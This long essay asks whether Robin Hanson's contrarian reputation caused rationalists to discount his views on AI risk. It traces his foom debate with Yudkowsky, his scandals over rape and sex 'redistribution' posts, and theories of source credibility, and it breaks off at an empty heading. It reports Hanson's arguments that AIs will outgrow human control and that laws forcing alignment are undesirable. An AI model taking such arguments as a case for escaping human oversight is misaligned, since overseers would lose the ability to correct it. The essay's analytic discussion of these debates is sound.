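# Did Robin Hanson's Contrarian Reputation Cause His Views on AI to Be Discounted?

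## Robin Hanson, his views on AI, and the question

Robin Hanson (born 1959) is an American economist at George Mason University in Virginia who writes about prediction markets, hidden motives and the long-run future, including artificial intelligence. He started Overcoming Bias, the blog from which the rationalist community grew. This loose community of people and online forums shares an interest in reasoning well, and it overlaps with effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good) and with AI safety research. Many rationalists fear that advanced AI will escape human control and kill or disempower everyone. Hanson has doubted this since 2008. Rationalists read and interview him, but most have not adopted his view. One possible reason is his reputation as a contrarian, someone who holds many views that most informed people reject. On this account, people who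 enjoy Hanson's ideas have learned not to believe them, and they treat his arguments about AI the same way.

Hanson came to economics late. According to his George Mason University biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, he took master's degrees in physics and philosophy at the University of Chicago, spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, and has a doctorate in social science from the California Institute of Technology. He mainly studies prediction markets, in which traders buy and sell bets on a future event and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. He was a principal architect of an early corporate prediction market at Xanadu in 1990 and of the Policy Analysis Market, a project of the US military research agency DARPA from 2001 to 2003.

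He has published two books with Oxford University Press. *The Age of Em* (2016) is a long forecast of a society of ems, his word for brain emulations, which are working software copies of particular human brains. *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), written with Kevin Simler, is about hidden motives and draws heavily on signaling, which means doing or saying something mainly to show others something about oneself, often without admitting it. His papers range over wiretaps, health insurance, the origin of life and interstellar colonization. Some of his blog posts, especially those about sex, caused public scandal.

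### The 2008 debate

Overcoming Bias began as a group blog. According to *Overcoming Bias*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, had already spent years on the dangers of machines smarter than people. In 2008 the two argued at length over foom, the scenario in which one AI system improves itself so fast that it soon overpowers everyone else. Yudkowsky thought foom likely enough to plan around. Hanson thought it possible but less likely than Yudkowsky did.

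The book of the exchange, by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, alternates between the two men's posts, starting with Hanson's "AI Go Foom" and Yudkowsky's "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", and includes contributions from James Miller and Carl Shulman. Several posts are about ems, or brain emulations. Hanson took seriously the possibility that the first human-level machines would be copies of brains, and he expected such machines to transform the whole economy without any one of them taking it over.

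Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 and moved there with other contributors, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. From then on, much of the community's discussion of AI took place on a site where Hanson was at most a visitor, which is relevant to why fewer people answered him later. He kept an institutional link as a research associate of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024. Its director was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* brought concerns like Yudkowsky's to a wide public.

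### His position on AI

Most of Hanson's position rests on a judgement about lumpiness, meaning how far progress comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps. He explained why it matters in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with Asya Bergal and Robert Long of AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop. Suppose human-level AI is on average 200 years away and will arrive in a single jump, without warning. Then every year carries a chance of 1 in 200, and half a percent next year is high enough to justify safety work now. Now suppose that human-level AI needs a great many separate advances. Quick ones and slow ones average out, and the arrival date bunches around the mean, in Hanson's illustration to within about 10 percent. The chance of arrival next year is then close to nil. (If there are *n* independent steps, each as unpredictable as the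 single jump, the spread of the total is about 1/√*n* of the mean, so 10 percent corresponds to roughly a hundred steps.)

Hanson used historical evidence to argue that progress is not very lumpy. Citations follow the same pattern in every academic field, he said, and the most cited papers collect only a small part of the total. The speed or efficiency of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800 rises fairly smoothly. He counted AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as a lump, but one in line with the previous seventy years of computing. Citations measure how much academics notice a paper, not how much it improved a machine, so the locomotive and computing records are stronger evidence. From this history, and a sense that researchers were nowhere near the goal, Hanson estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away.

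Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) restates the point in terms of breadth. He accepts that narrow technologies jump, but argues that many such jumps add up to fairly smooth change in a broad category such as energy or transport. "Mental tasks" is a broader category than either, so an insight that carried one team far beyond everyone else across all mental tasks would be wildly out of line with the historical record. He has since granted something like an exception for the three largest changes in human history (the arrival of humans, farming and industry), each of which he thinks probably came from one underlying innovation. But he replies that large parts of the world then took off together, and no tiny part exterminated the rest. Much depends on which comparison one starts from, since the record of technologies like locomotives offers little reassurance to someone who thinks a general-purpose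 mind has more in common with the arrival of humans.

If progress is gradual, many AI systems of similar strength will exist at once, and Hanson relies on them to keep each other in check. People mostly harm one another, he wrote in 2022, through roles such as employer, landlord or army, and competition for those roles limits the harm. In his example, a taxi firm notices when its scheduling AI stops sending cars to waiting passengers, and replaces it. He admits that an AI in charge of a whole firm, or an army, could do substantial damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But human managers and generals have staged coups too, and he thinks the usual defences mostly suffice. To protect bystanders from other people's cars or planes, he would rely on legal liability and insurance. The argument requires that no system be far stronger than the others, so it depends on his case on lumpiness.

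Hanson also questioned whether work on controlling AI should start early. In 2019 he asked his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of building up a field to study nuclear war or police invasions of privacy. In May 2022, *Foom update* (Hanson, 2022) added cars and international courts as things nobody in the year 1000 could have worked out how to control. He argues that control depends on the details of the thing, so people have usually waited for concrete examples, and that money invested now will pay for more analysis later. He also worried in 2019 that years of early alarm would teach the public to ignore the warnings by the time they were needed. He did not object to a few small groups working on unlikely scenarios, but he lamented that so many of the people willing to think about the far future had made foom their default. He told AI Impacts that more people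 seemed to have distanced themselves from foom over time, yet he had not heard many other reasons for starting early. He was still asking for such a reason in June 2022.

Hanson's latest full statement of his views is *AI is Acceleration* (February 2026). He opens with his credentials (a former AI researcher, then for decades an economist and futurist, and one of the few to specialize in the social impact of AI) and adds that recent events have not taught much more about the subject. "So listen when I tell you", he writes, that most of the issues people have with AI are issues they have with the future, which AI might only bring sooner. This opening is striking given the question here, since he asks readers to give his claims extra weight because of who he is.

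Hanson expects that once AIs can do nearly all human work and multiply quickly, wages will fall to the cost of running an AI, well below what a human needs to live. He advises people to insure themselves against this. He regards AIs as humanity's descendants. He argues that descendants have always changed their values and become able to win most conflicts with their ancestors, and he expects the same of AIs unless humans acquire unprecedented powers to prevent it. In another post, "AI Solution to Cultural Drift?", he worries that frightened people will pass laws forcing AI to be "aligned" with human culture, which would stop AIs from evolving better-adapted cultures of their own. On September 25, 2026, Hanson published "Don't Other AIs" on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, about the human habit of treating outsiders as an alien and inferior group. It drew 70 comments, more than twice as many as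 any other recent post on the blog. Most of those other posts were about culture and morality.

In 2019 and 2022, Hanson mostly disputed when to begin work on controlling AI. By 2026 he was also disputing how much control people should want. Someone could agree that safety work in 2008 was premature and still recoil from letting AIs go their own way, so a person who dismisses him today may not be dismissing the argument he made in 2019.

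### Attention, engagement and adoption

The claim that a community discounted someone is vague, because people can take up a thinker's work to different degrees. The least demanding degree is attention, which means reading or citing him. In *AI #170*, a 2026 issue of his newsletter on AI, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Hanson on how Hanson uses language models. So a prominent writer in the community still follows Hanson, but the quotation isn't about whether AI is dangerous.

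Engagement means that people answer Hanson's arguments, as *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* does. After the new chatbots appeared, Hanson wrote that past trends imply a transition of roughly a decade to an economy dominated by AI, and that a decade is plenty of time for ordinary software testing to reveal problems. The reply quotes that passage, traces his estimate of a decade to his table of past modes of economic growth, and disputes the extrapolation.

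Adoption means that people accept his conclusions. After an interview with Hanson, the political commentator Richard Hanania reported in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that he felt "much more optimistic" about his children reaching adulthood. But Hanania does not work in AI safety and, by his own account, had thought about the subject for much less time than Hanson. A convert from inside the field would be much stronger evidence. Adoption is also the hardest of these to trace. People who had moved away from foom by 2019 were closer to Hanson's view on lumpiness, but they may have changed their minds independently of him.

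### The claim and its rivals

A reputation discount means giving a claim less weight because of who makes it, regardless of the argument for it. The claim to test is that Hanson's reputation caused rationalists to discount his views on AI in this way. If it did, one would expect them to keep reading him but seldom reply, and to take the same arguments more seriously from someone less controversial. One would also expect their replies to become less frequent as his reputation worsened, and not before.

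There are four other explanations to set against it.

1. Critics judged the arguments wrong. In that case one would expect published objections that name the premise at fault, and the same verdict when a respectable author offers the same argument.
2. Hanson stopped reading the field's newer work. One would then expect critics to complain about particular writings he had not answered, and to lose interest at about the time he fell behind. He conceded in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* that he had read only a small fraction of what people had written.
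3. His scenario came to look dated. If so, critics would point to events, above all the rise of language models, that sit badly with ems and with a wait of a century or more, and other people who had bet on ems would have lost their audience too.
4. The field grew past all its early voices. One would then expect the other participants in the 2008 debate to have faded about as much as Hanson did, whatever people thought of them.

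Several of these explanations could be true at once, and they can reinforce each other. Someone whose arguments go unanswered has less reason to keep up with the literature, and falling behind gives critics a better excuse not to answer him. So even if Hanson missed important work, his reputation could still be partly to blame, unless he fell behind before critics stopped responding.

The growth of the field is the easiest of the four explanations to start with. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, dates the basic story of AI doom to mailing lists, white papers and the two group blogs, mostly between 2005 and 2008, and notes that many more people then became interested in AI safety. That fits the explanation, since any single voice would count for less in a larger field. But the reviewer estimates that roughly the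 first two thirds of the book is that old story, and Yudkowsky could still get a hearing for it, so growth alone did not silence everyone who was arguing in 2008. It may have been harder on those who, like Hanson, argued from outside the forums where the newcomers gathered.

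## How he became known as a contrarian

Hanson calls himself a contrarian, and *Three Kinds of Contrarian*, an undated post on Overcoming Bias, sets out his theory of when people should be contrarian. He argues that abstract beliefs come mostly from "vibes" or from analysis. Vibes are an intuitive sense of how a belief fits with a person's friends, status and other opinions. Analysis means checking the belief against data and established theory. Hanson thinks most experts do analysis within their own narrow field, go by vibes everywhere else, and take some care to keep their expertise from disturbing their other beliefs.

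Hanson says he is contrarian in two ways. First, he accepts what specific expert data imply even when most experts in neighbouring fields side with the vibes. His examples are the value of democracy and the health value of medicine, and he thinks the evidence puts medicine's value well below its popular reputation. Second, he tries not to favour economics. He presumes that thousands of people who have studied a subject for decades have learned something, and when two fields conflict he looks for a standard that belongs to neither. A third kind of contrarian simply embraces the opposite vibes. Hanson expects this to lead to error more often than wisdom, and considers it less accurate than plain conformity.

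By this account, Hanson doesn't pick opinions because they are unpopular, and "deliberate contrarian" comes closer to describing where he looks for ideas. In a Quora answer that HuffPost republished, *You May Be a Contrarian, but That Doesn't Necessarily Make You Correct*, he wrote that people like him are "especially eager" to find ways that conventional wisdom could be wrong, and that it makes sense for them to choose their careers accordingly. In *Contrarian on Questions*, the philosophy site Daily Nous summarized his advice that, because knowingly disagreeing with others is irrational or dishonest, contrarians should ask unusual questions rather than aim for unusual answers.

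Hanson sometimes goes to odd lengths to avoid relying on his own judgment. After he got tenure, he wrote a paragraph on each of ten possible research projects, emailed the list to friends, family and associates, and scored the 56 replies. Four ways of weighting the replies all ranked a book on disagreement first, just ahead of one on prediction markets. His George Mason colleague Bryan Caplan described this in *Contrarian Like a Conformist* on the blog Bet On It.

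Still, an eager search for error has a cost even when the searcher is honest. Suppose that one conventional belief in twenty is wrong, and that a careful checker catches nine tenths of the errors but also condemns a tenth of the sound beliefs. Out of a thousand beliefs he will rightly reject 45 and wrongly reject 95. About two thirds of his heresies will be mistaken, although he never chose one for its shock value. (The numbers are invented, and a better checker would do better.)

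In *Best Case Contrarians*, Hanson says that on questions with a numerical answer the median opinion is the most accurate on average, which he calls "bad news for contrarians". He defends contrarians who have a talent for knowing when to leave a crowd that is caught in a trap. His example is salmon, which swim up dangerous rivers to mate, though only a third survive the trip. If one salmon proposed that everyone stay and mate at the river's mouth, the others should suspect that it was a weak swimmer, since weak swimmers have the most to gain. But a salmon that sees the trap unusually clearly, or judges mates well by other means, is also more likely to propose this. If success is valuable enough, most of such a contrarian's attempts can fail and still have been worth making. This is a better defence of a start-up than of a forecast, because someone who wants to know whether an AI could overpower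 everyone needs an accurate probability, and Hanson doesn't claim that even his best-case contrarian is better at finding the truth in general.

In November 2017 he applied these ideas to his old debating partner. *Why Be Contrarian?* is his review of Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, in which Yudkowsky encourages readers to trust their own judgement more, including on which side is right when experts disagree. Hanson liked the half of the book about broken institutions. He was unpersuaded by the half about disagreement. Formal theory implies that two people who are trying to be accurate, and who understand how disagreement works, should not be able to foresee how their opinions will differ. To pick the right side among disputing experts, a reader would have to be better than those experts at judging his own reliability, and beating the general public at it isn't enough. Yudkowsky,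 he thought, had offered no evidence that studying probability theory and cognitive biases makes anyone that good. (He allowed that someone attempting a big advance may do well to assume his own superiority within that subject.)

Hanson says in the review that Yudkowsky is "even more contrarian" than he is. Hanson is hardly a neutral judge, but in 2017 Yudkowsky's expectation that a single machine would seize the world was at least as far from ordinary opinion as Hanson's doubt about it. If so, being contrarian can't by itself explain why many rationalists discounted Hanson, because they were listening to Yudkowsky at the time. Any discount due to Hanson's reputation would have to come from something more specific, such as which unpopular views he defended or how he argued for them.

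### Hidden motives

Hanson is most closely associated with the theory in *The Elephant in the Brain*, which the book's chapter on medicine illustrates. When King Charles II of England fell suddenly ill in February 1685, his doctors made him swallow a toxic metal, blistered his scalp, attached pigeon droppings to his feet, prodded him with a red-hot poker and gave him drops from a human skull. They kept the public informed of it all, and the king died within the week. Wiblin and Harris (2018) opened *Why we have to lie to ourselves* with this story when they interviewed Hanson for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist group that gives career advice.

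Hanson and Simler argue that medical care works partly like a gift. Sick people want to see that others will go to trouble for them, and relatives and courtiers want to be seen doing so. Elaborate and costly treatment serves both purposes whether or not it heals anyone, so people keep demanding it with little interest in whether it works. The doctors and the family needn't be lying. According to the theory, people hide such motives from themselves because they are more convincing when they sincerely believe the noble reason they give. Hanson's claim that modern patients also buy far too much medicine later led to a long dispute with the blogger Scott Alexander. In *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception*, an interview from February 2018, the economist Tyler Cowen, another colleague, summarized the general pattern to him as "politics is not about policy, medicine is not about health",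 and went on to include laughter and food.

This understandably irritates people who argue with him. They offer reasons, and he asks what purpose those reasons serve. Sincerely denying a hidden motive doesn't help them, because his theory already allows for sincerity. The theory may describe how people behave on average and still be nearly impossible to refute in one's own case. In 2018, Hanson's best guess about why so many people had been furious with him was that advocates of gender policies had been "so happy" to find a visible group of woman-hating men that they spoke of little else. "Politics isn't mainly about policy, after all", he added. Yet he had objected to this kind of explanation in his review of Yudkowsky, where he wrote that each side in a dispute claims to be right because the others are "less sincere and more selfish". Hanson suspects everyone's motives, which is fairer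 than suspecting only his opponents', but each opponent still hears that their own arguments are a cover for something else. This is also close to a reputation discount, since it gives people a reason to look past an argument to the person making it.

### Betting on terrorism

Hanson's first public scandal was over the Policy Analysis Market, a DARPA project he helped design. It would have let traders bet on political and military developments in the Middle East so that officials could use the prices as forecasts. In July 2003 senators denounced it as a scheme for betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon promptly cancelled it. Critics objected that it is obscene to profit from deaths and that terrorists might bet on their own attacks.

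Hanson later wrote cheerfully about the affair in a short autobiography on the prediction-market site Midas Oracle. He recalled that it had brought him heavy media attention for a while and helped to start the prediction market industry. He also credited it with tipping the decision to give him tenure in 2005: "my colleagues liked my being denounced by Senators". This is only his own recollection, with a smiley attached, and the tenure committee may have had other reasons. But it suggests that the same event could hurt him with politicians and help him with economists.

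*Fortune* headlined its profile of Hanson "The Man Who Would Have Us Bet On Terrorism", according to the reference list in a copy of the encyclopedia entry *Robin Hanson*. In the rest of the headline, *Fortune* mentioned that he also wanted to discard democracy and freeze people's heads, and conceded that he might have a point, but only about the betting. The magazine was already taking one of his ideas seriously and treating the others as entertainment.

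### Rape and infidelity

In 2009 Hanson wrote two posts that compared rape with cuckoldry, by which he meant a wife deceiving her husband into raising another man's child. He returned to the subject in 2010 on Overcoming Bias, arguing that cuckoldry is biologically the "bigger reproductive harm", so he expected people to have inherited feelings about it at least as strong as their feelings about rape. He also said he had evidence that most men would rather be raped than cuckolded, and asked why the law then punishes rape so much more.

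Readers had answered that a deceived husband may never find out, and that rape causes physical harm and trauma. To remove those differences, Hanson asked readers to imagine a man who drugs a woman unconscious, rapes her "gently", leaving no injury and no memory, and tries to keep it secret. He predicted that most people would still want the law to punish this far more than cuckoldry. He passed on a colleague's suggestion that the reason was gender bias: women seem feminist and men seem chivalrous when they rail against rape, while "no one looks good complaining about cuckoldry". Then he asked for other explanations.

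One commenter gave the obvious answer, that violating a contract is different from violating a person. Hanson's example removes the injury and the memory, but someone's body is still used without her consent, and most of his critics think that is the crime. They will judge the altered case much as they judged the original, so signaling isn't needed to explain their reaction. The biological premise doesn't help him much either. It might predict how strongly people feel about a harm, but it can't settle what the law should do about it.

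He responded with two additions to the post. On December 1, after 95 comments, he complained that almost all of them ignored his "gentle silent" condition and argued about ordinary rape. In October 2013 he added a warning at the top for readers who might find the subject disturbing, but he left the argument unchanged. When a journalist raised it again in 2018, he answered that saying other acts may be as harmful does not "support or minimize rape." That is logically fair, but it doesn't explain why he needed such an example to make the comparison work.

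People still discuss the post. *Truth is more realistic than fiction* (2025), on a statistics blog at Columbia University, opens by quoting it at length and mentions the "notoriety" it brought Hanson. Someone who comes across his name today can easily read this post before anything he has written about AI.

### "Redistribution" of sex

In April 2018 a man drove a van into pedestrians in Toronto. A post on his Facebook page had hailed an "Incel Rebellion". Incels are an online subculture of men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, some of them violently hostile to women. Three days after the attack Hanson published *Two Types of Envy*. He had long wondered why public concern about inequality centres on income within one nation, which he counts as the smallest of at least seven kinds of inequality. He suggested that people who keep telling the poor that they are poor seem to want to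 induce envy to win political support for redistribution, and that their fondness for stories of revolution carries an implicit threat. People with little access to sex, he wrote, might plausibly suffer "to a similar degree as those with low income", and might organize and make threats in the same way. He added in parentheses that sex "could be directly redistributed", or that cash might compensate those who went without. He was struck that hardly anyone worried about both inequalities.

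Hanson had been asking nearly the same question for nine years when he tied it to a mass killing, within days of the attack. When the podcast Economics Detective (2018) devoted an episode to the scandal, its host traced the background through Hanson's older posts, including "Unequal Beauty Silence" from 2009 and "Inequality Talk Is About Grabbing" from 2013.

He summarized the post in a tweet, which drew hostile replies. By his account in *A Pullable Thread of the Social Fabric*, most people assumed that he wanted women raped, and some said they would work to get him fired and arrested. On April 27 he added responses to the post. He wrote that he meant inequality among women as well as men, and that he wasn't much drawn to redistribution unless it worked as insurance. He said that "redistribute" only means to change a distribution, and that legal prostitution, cash, and social pressure toward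 monogamy would all change one without force.

Critics who had read him more carefully had other complaints. The philosopher John Holbo (2018), in *Own Troll*, read the post as a failed attempt to trap people who favour redistributing goods into favouring the redistribution of sex. Holbo thought it easy to explain why one might favour the first and not rape. Jordan Weissman, in a *Slate* profile of April 29 titled "Is Robin Hanson America's Creepiest Economist?", accused him of seizing on a massacre to "razz progressives". He also objected to Hanson's habit of "raising questions" about explosive subjects without taking a stand, a practice Hanson recommends to contrarians. Asking an unusual question in a seminar commits the speaker to little, but someone who reads it on Twitter will guess which answer the author has in mind.

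Weissman brought up the rape post too, and said that a reader of the blog might well conclude that Hanson thinks men are owed sex. *The Weird And Wonderful World of Sex Inequality* (2018), by the feminist blogger Echidne of the Snakes, also opens by reminding readers of the 2010 post before criticizing the new one. This is a clear case of an old scandal changing how people read a new argument. But these readers were outside the rationalist community and both arguments were about sex, so it is weak evidence about how rationalists treated his views on AI.

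Hanson answered the "creepy" charge first, on May 2, in *Why Economics Is, And Should Be, Creepy*. He explained that economists upset people by applying words from official life, such as "market" and "redistribution", to personal life, where people don't want them. Two days later *Slate* ran Weissman's interview with him, part of which Econlib (2018) reproduced. Weissman objected that money is a matter of survival. Hanson replied that nearly everyone in America is rich by historical standards and in little danger of dying for lack of money. Weissman asked whether not dying was really the standard. "Well that's the one you mentioned!" Hanson said, and Weissman moved on. In a defence of his "dear friend" for Econlib, Caplan sided with Hanson's reply, though he thought the survival objection was one of the better ones.

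After what he called a civility pause, Hanson published a long clarification in late June, *Comparing Income & Sex Redistribution*, which opens with a notice that "I rarely value signal". He compared a sexual pairing to a job, arguing that governments redistribute income while leaving employers and employees free to refuse each other, and that policies about sex could leave everyone equally free to refuse. The next day, in *Responses to Sex Inequality Critics*, he went through nine articles from eight large media outlets one by one.

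Some of those critics had misrepresented him. Samantha Cole of *Motherboard* summarized his view in a sentence he never wrote and put it in quotation marks. Jia Tolentino of *The New Yorker* called his post a "flippantly dehumanizing thought experiment", which he dismissed as a dig. Alexandra Scaggs of the *Financial Times* made a proper argument, that income is a flow of wealth that can pass from one person to another, whereas sex is an agreement between two people that nobody can transfer. Hanson answered that jobs are also untransferable agreements between two people, yet governments redistribute income. But governments do that by taxing wages, which can change hands while the job stays where it is, and sex produces nothing like a wage to tax. His analogy supports paying people compensation, and perhaps also changing the conditions under which couples meet, but it does little to explain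 how sex could be redistributed "directly".

He insisted throughout that he had neither supported nor opposed any specific policy. That is accurate, and those who accused him of advocating rape were wrong, but he wasn't quite as neutral as he claimed. He had begun the original post by saying that people who worry about income stir up envy, and in his additions of April 27 he wrote that "we can and should ask" how to get more sex to people who want it. The dispute continued in 2021, when the philosopher Amia Srinivasan wrote in *The Right to Sex* that he opposed redistributing wealth and was accusing progressives of hypocrisy. Hanson replied that he had taken no side on wealth and had only noticed that the two groups don't overlap. But he had told his readers in 2018 that most such redistribution didn't attract him, so Srinivasan's description was simplified but had some basis in what he wrote.

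### Strangeness as a merit

Not all of Hanson's friends thought the post was well judged. David Henderson, who defended him on Econlib, called the *Slate* profile a "hatchet job" and the "redistribution professor" title of the later interview misleading, but he also remarked that Hanson had used "a grisly news hook", as was his habit. Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at *The New York Times*, introduced Hanson to readers as a "noted brilliant weirdo". Douthat wrote about him because he thought there is often something interesting in a subject when eccentrics from very different worlds start talking about it, though he warned that this doesn't guarantee wisdom.

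This way of valuing Hanson was well established by then. A writer for the Yale student magazine *The Politic* once asked Caplan to recommend a smart and innovative contrarian to learn from over a summer. Caplan answered "Robin Hanson!", and within eleven minutes Hanson agreed to let the writer visit and argue with him. After more than twenty hours of conversation, the writer produced The Politic's *Robin Hanson, One [Futurist] to Rule Them All*, in which Cowen says that those who speak regularly with Hanson "know how brightly his star blazes". In *The Zeroth Commandment*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson ranks "Are Disagreements Honest?", a paper by Cowen and Hanson, among the most "worldview-destabilizing" documents he has read.

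80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organization closer to the rationalists, released its interview with Hanson on March 28, 2018, a month before the scandal over redistribution. Wiblin introduced him as a guest with distinctive "Hansonian" views and predicted that most subscribers would find the conversation entertaining. The links for listeners included a list of "Fourteen wild ideas from Robin Hanson". The organization was thus already recommending him warmly, and partly for his wildness, before the scandal, which may have strengthened that image but can't have created it.

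The best-known tribute of this kind is Caplan's, which Cowen quoted in his 2007 book *Discover Your Inner Economist*. When a typical economist tells Caplan about his latest research, Caplan thinks it may be true and forgets about it. When Hanson does, Caplan's first reaction is that it's impossible, and then he thinks about it for years. Caplan meant this as high praise, but he doesn't say how often he eventually decided that Hanson was right.

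## How a speaker's reputation affects belief: theory and experiments

Caplan's way of listening to Hanson, disbelieving him at first and then thinking about his ideas for years, may be quite reasonable. People take most of what they know on someone's word, and some people's word deserves more weight than others'. This section considers how large a discount a contrarian could fairly expect, then looks at the discounts people apply in experiments.

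### When a discount is reasonable

How much a bare assertion should change a listener's mind depends on two numbers: how likely the speaker is to make the claim if it is true, and how likely if it is false. Take a thousand unusual claims, a tenth of them true. A careful expert asserts half of the 100 true ones, which makes 50, and a twentieth of the 900 false ones, which makes 45. Someone who hears the expert assert one of these claims, and knows nothing else about it, should give it 50 chances in 95, or about 53 percent. A habitual contrarian also asserts half of the true ones, but he asserts a quarter of the false ones as well, which makes 225. When he makes a claim, it has 50 chances in 275 of being true, or about 18 percent. (All these numbers are invented.)

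The same calculation is quicker with odds, which start at 1 to 9 for the claim. The expert is ten times as likely to assert the claim if it is true as if it is false, so his assertion multiplies the odds by ten, giving 10 to 9. For the contrarian the ratio is only two, so his assertion raises the odds to 2 to 9.

The contrarian in this example identifies as many truths as the expert does, but a listener who gives his claims about a third as much credence as the expert's is treating him fairly. His word should still raise the listener's belief from 10 percent to 18 percent. A listener who took his support for a claim as a reason to doubt it would have to think that he says such things more often when they are false than when they are true, and few people are that unreliable.

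The second number is hard to estimate for a real person. A reader would need to know how often Hanson's unusual claims have turned out false, including the dull, forgotten ones, but mostly the memorable ones circulate. The number also varies by subject. Someone who thinks Hanson was badly wrong about sex and inequality has some reason to doubt his judgement, but much less reason to doubt his reading of the history of technology.

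The effect of a contrarian reputation also depends on whether the claim is unusual. Doubting foom was a minority opinion among the rationalists of 2008, but it was closer to the ordinary view outside their circle. A contrarian who sides with ordinary opinion is going against his habit, so his word should count for more on that question than his general reputation suggests.

Some people in the community apply this kind of test to Yudkowsky. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, weighs his current claims about AI against his earlier ones. Its main point about take-off speeds is that great confidence in a fast take-off (roughly, "foom") was unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s because the arguments still had significant gaps. After commenters offered a more charitable reading of another example, the author conceded that it needed more caveats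 or should be removed. Because the post gives its reasons for discounting Yudkowsky's views, readers can dispute them one at a time.

### Arguments and their authors

In his 2007 essay "Argument Screens Off Authority", Yudkowsky argued that a speaker's authority should matter much less once the speaker gives reasons. He imagined a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising statement about rocks. With only their word to go on, anyone would believe the geologist sooner. But if both then make full technical cases that are equally good, with references that check out, the geologist keeps at best a slight advantage. If instead one speaker has a good argument and the other a bad one, learning that they have the same credentials does nothing to close the gap between their claims.

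Yudkowsky explained the difference with the example of a sprinkler. Suppose that the sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night and that the pavement is slippery 90 percent of the time when the sprinkler is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 percent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90 percent, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler. Statisticians say that the sprinkler screens off the night. Yudkowsky claims that the truth likewise affects an expert's opinion only through the evidence, so a reader who has the evidence no longer needs the opinion.

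Suppose a reader works through an argument of a kind that is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds that the claim is true go from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31 percent, whoever wrote the argument. If the careful expert wrote it, the reader's belief falls from 53 percent to 31 percent, because the argument is weaker than the expert's record led the reader to expect. If the contrarian wrote it, belief rises from 18 percent to 31 percent. A reader who counted the speaker's word and his argument as separate pieces of evidence would reach 82 percent for the expert and 47 percent for the contrarian. Both figures are too high if the speaker had no evidence beyond the argument.

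That condition often fails. A commenter on the essay whom others address as Robin, evidently Hanson, objected that people rarely present full technical cases, and that the arguments they do present are often a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky had already partly allowed for this. He wrote that a better authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and that some steps in an argument rest on intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. He would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself.

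Readers can check part of Hanson's case on AI for themselves. They can look up the records of locomotives and computers to see whether progress was smooth. But his sense in 2019 that researchers were nowhere near human-level AI was a matter of judgement, so readers can reasonably ask how good his judgement usually is.

A second difficulty is selection. Suppose that one attempt to find a persuasive argument succeeds for 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, which gives the ratio of four used above. If a writer tries five independent lines of argument and publishes whichever one works, he will find something for nearly every true claim, but also for about 67 percent of false ones. The same argument should then raise the reader's belief from 10 percent to only about 14. The argument itself is no worse, but the reader now knows that the writer would probably have found one even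 if the claim were false. Hanson says he is eager to find ways that conventional wisdom could be wrong, so this applies to him, as it does to anyone with a cause. A writer's eagerness matters much less once the reader has looked for the best arguments on the other side.

The third difficulty is that reading takes time. Someone with one free afternoon and two long essays, one by the expert and one by the contrarian, has good reason to start with the expert's. If he never gets to the contrarian's, his belief stays at 18 percent, when reading it would have raised his belief to 31. Reputation can have a large effect here because he hasn't read the argument that would screen it off. He can also truthfully say that he has never discounted an argument because of its author. But if his career rests on the forecast, an 18 percent chance that it is mistaken may well justify another afternoon of reading.

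### What a group tolerates

Social psychologists have also studied how much odd behaviour a group will tolerate from one of its members. Hollander (1958), in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, proposed that a member builds up a balance of the others' good impressions of him, which determines how far he can depart from their expectations before they punish him. Competence at the group's activities adds to the balance, as do qualities such as friendliness or status outside the group. Departing from the group's expectations reduces it, though Hollander thought the same offence reduces a high-status member's balance less than a marginal member's. When the balance reaches zero, the others no longer regard him as a member.

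Hollander was trying to explain why leaders seem both to follow their group's norms and to change them. He proposed that they conform and prove themselves competent early on, then use the credit this earns them to depart from the norms. He ran no experiment for the paper, and he acknowledged that treating a whole group as giving a member one shared amount of credit is only an approximation. Still, the theory fits Hanson's position fairly well. Hanson started the blog the rationalist community grew out of and wrote many of its early posts, which would have earned him a lot of credit there. Hollander also held that a person has separate credit in each group he belongs to, so *Slate*'s readers could shun Hanson without directly reducing his credit among rationalists.

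Two details complicate this. First, a member uses up credit by departing from what the group expects, and rationalists expect odd ideas from Hanson. A bizarre proposal about medicine may use up none of his credit, or even add to it, while doubts about AI risk go against something that many of them hold dear. Second, Hollander warned against assuming that a person with plenty of credit must have influence. Credit is the group's tolerance, so a member can have enough of it to say whatever he likes for eighteen years without persuading anybody. The theory therefore explains why the group respects Hanson, but not why it discounts his views.

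Other research is about who dares to deviate. Phillips (2001) describes a series of studies in which conformity was highest among people in the middle of a group, because those at the top felt sure of their acceptance and those at the bottom had little to lose. Hanson is a tenured professor who founded the forum, so his position is very secure. That may help explain why he keeps saying unpopular things, but it doesn't explain how listeners judge them.

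The French psychologist Serge Moscovici studied when a dissenting minority changes the majority's mind. In his best-known experiment, from the late 1960s, people in small groups named the colour of blue slides while a planted minority called them green. The minority had a small effect when its members said green every time, and hardly any when they were inconsistent. Hanson has been consistent about foom, but consistency presumably impresses people because they can't easily explain it away, and they can explain Hanson's by his reputation for disagreeing about everything. The experiment also involved no arguments, only people naming colours.

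### Political disagreement and unrelated skill

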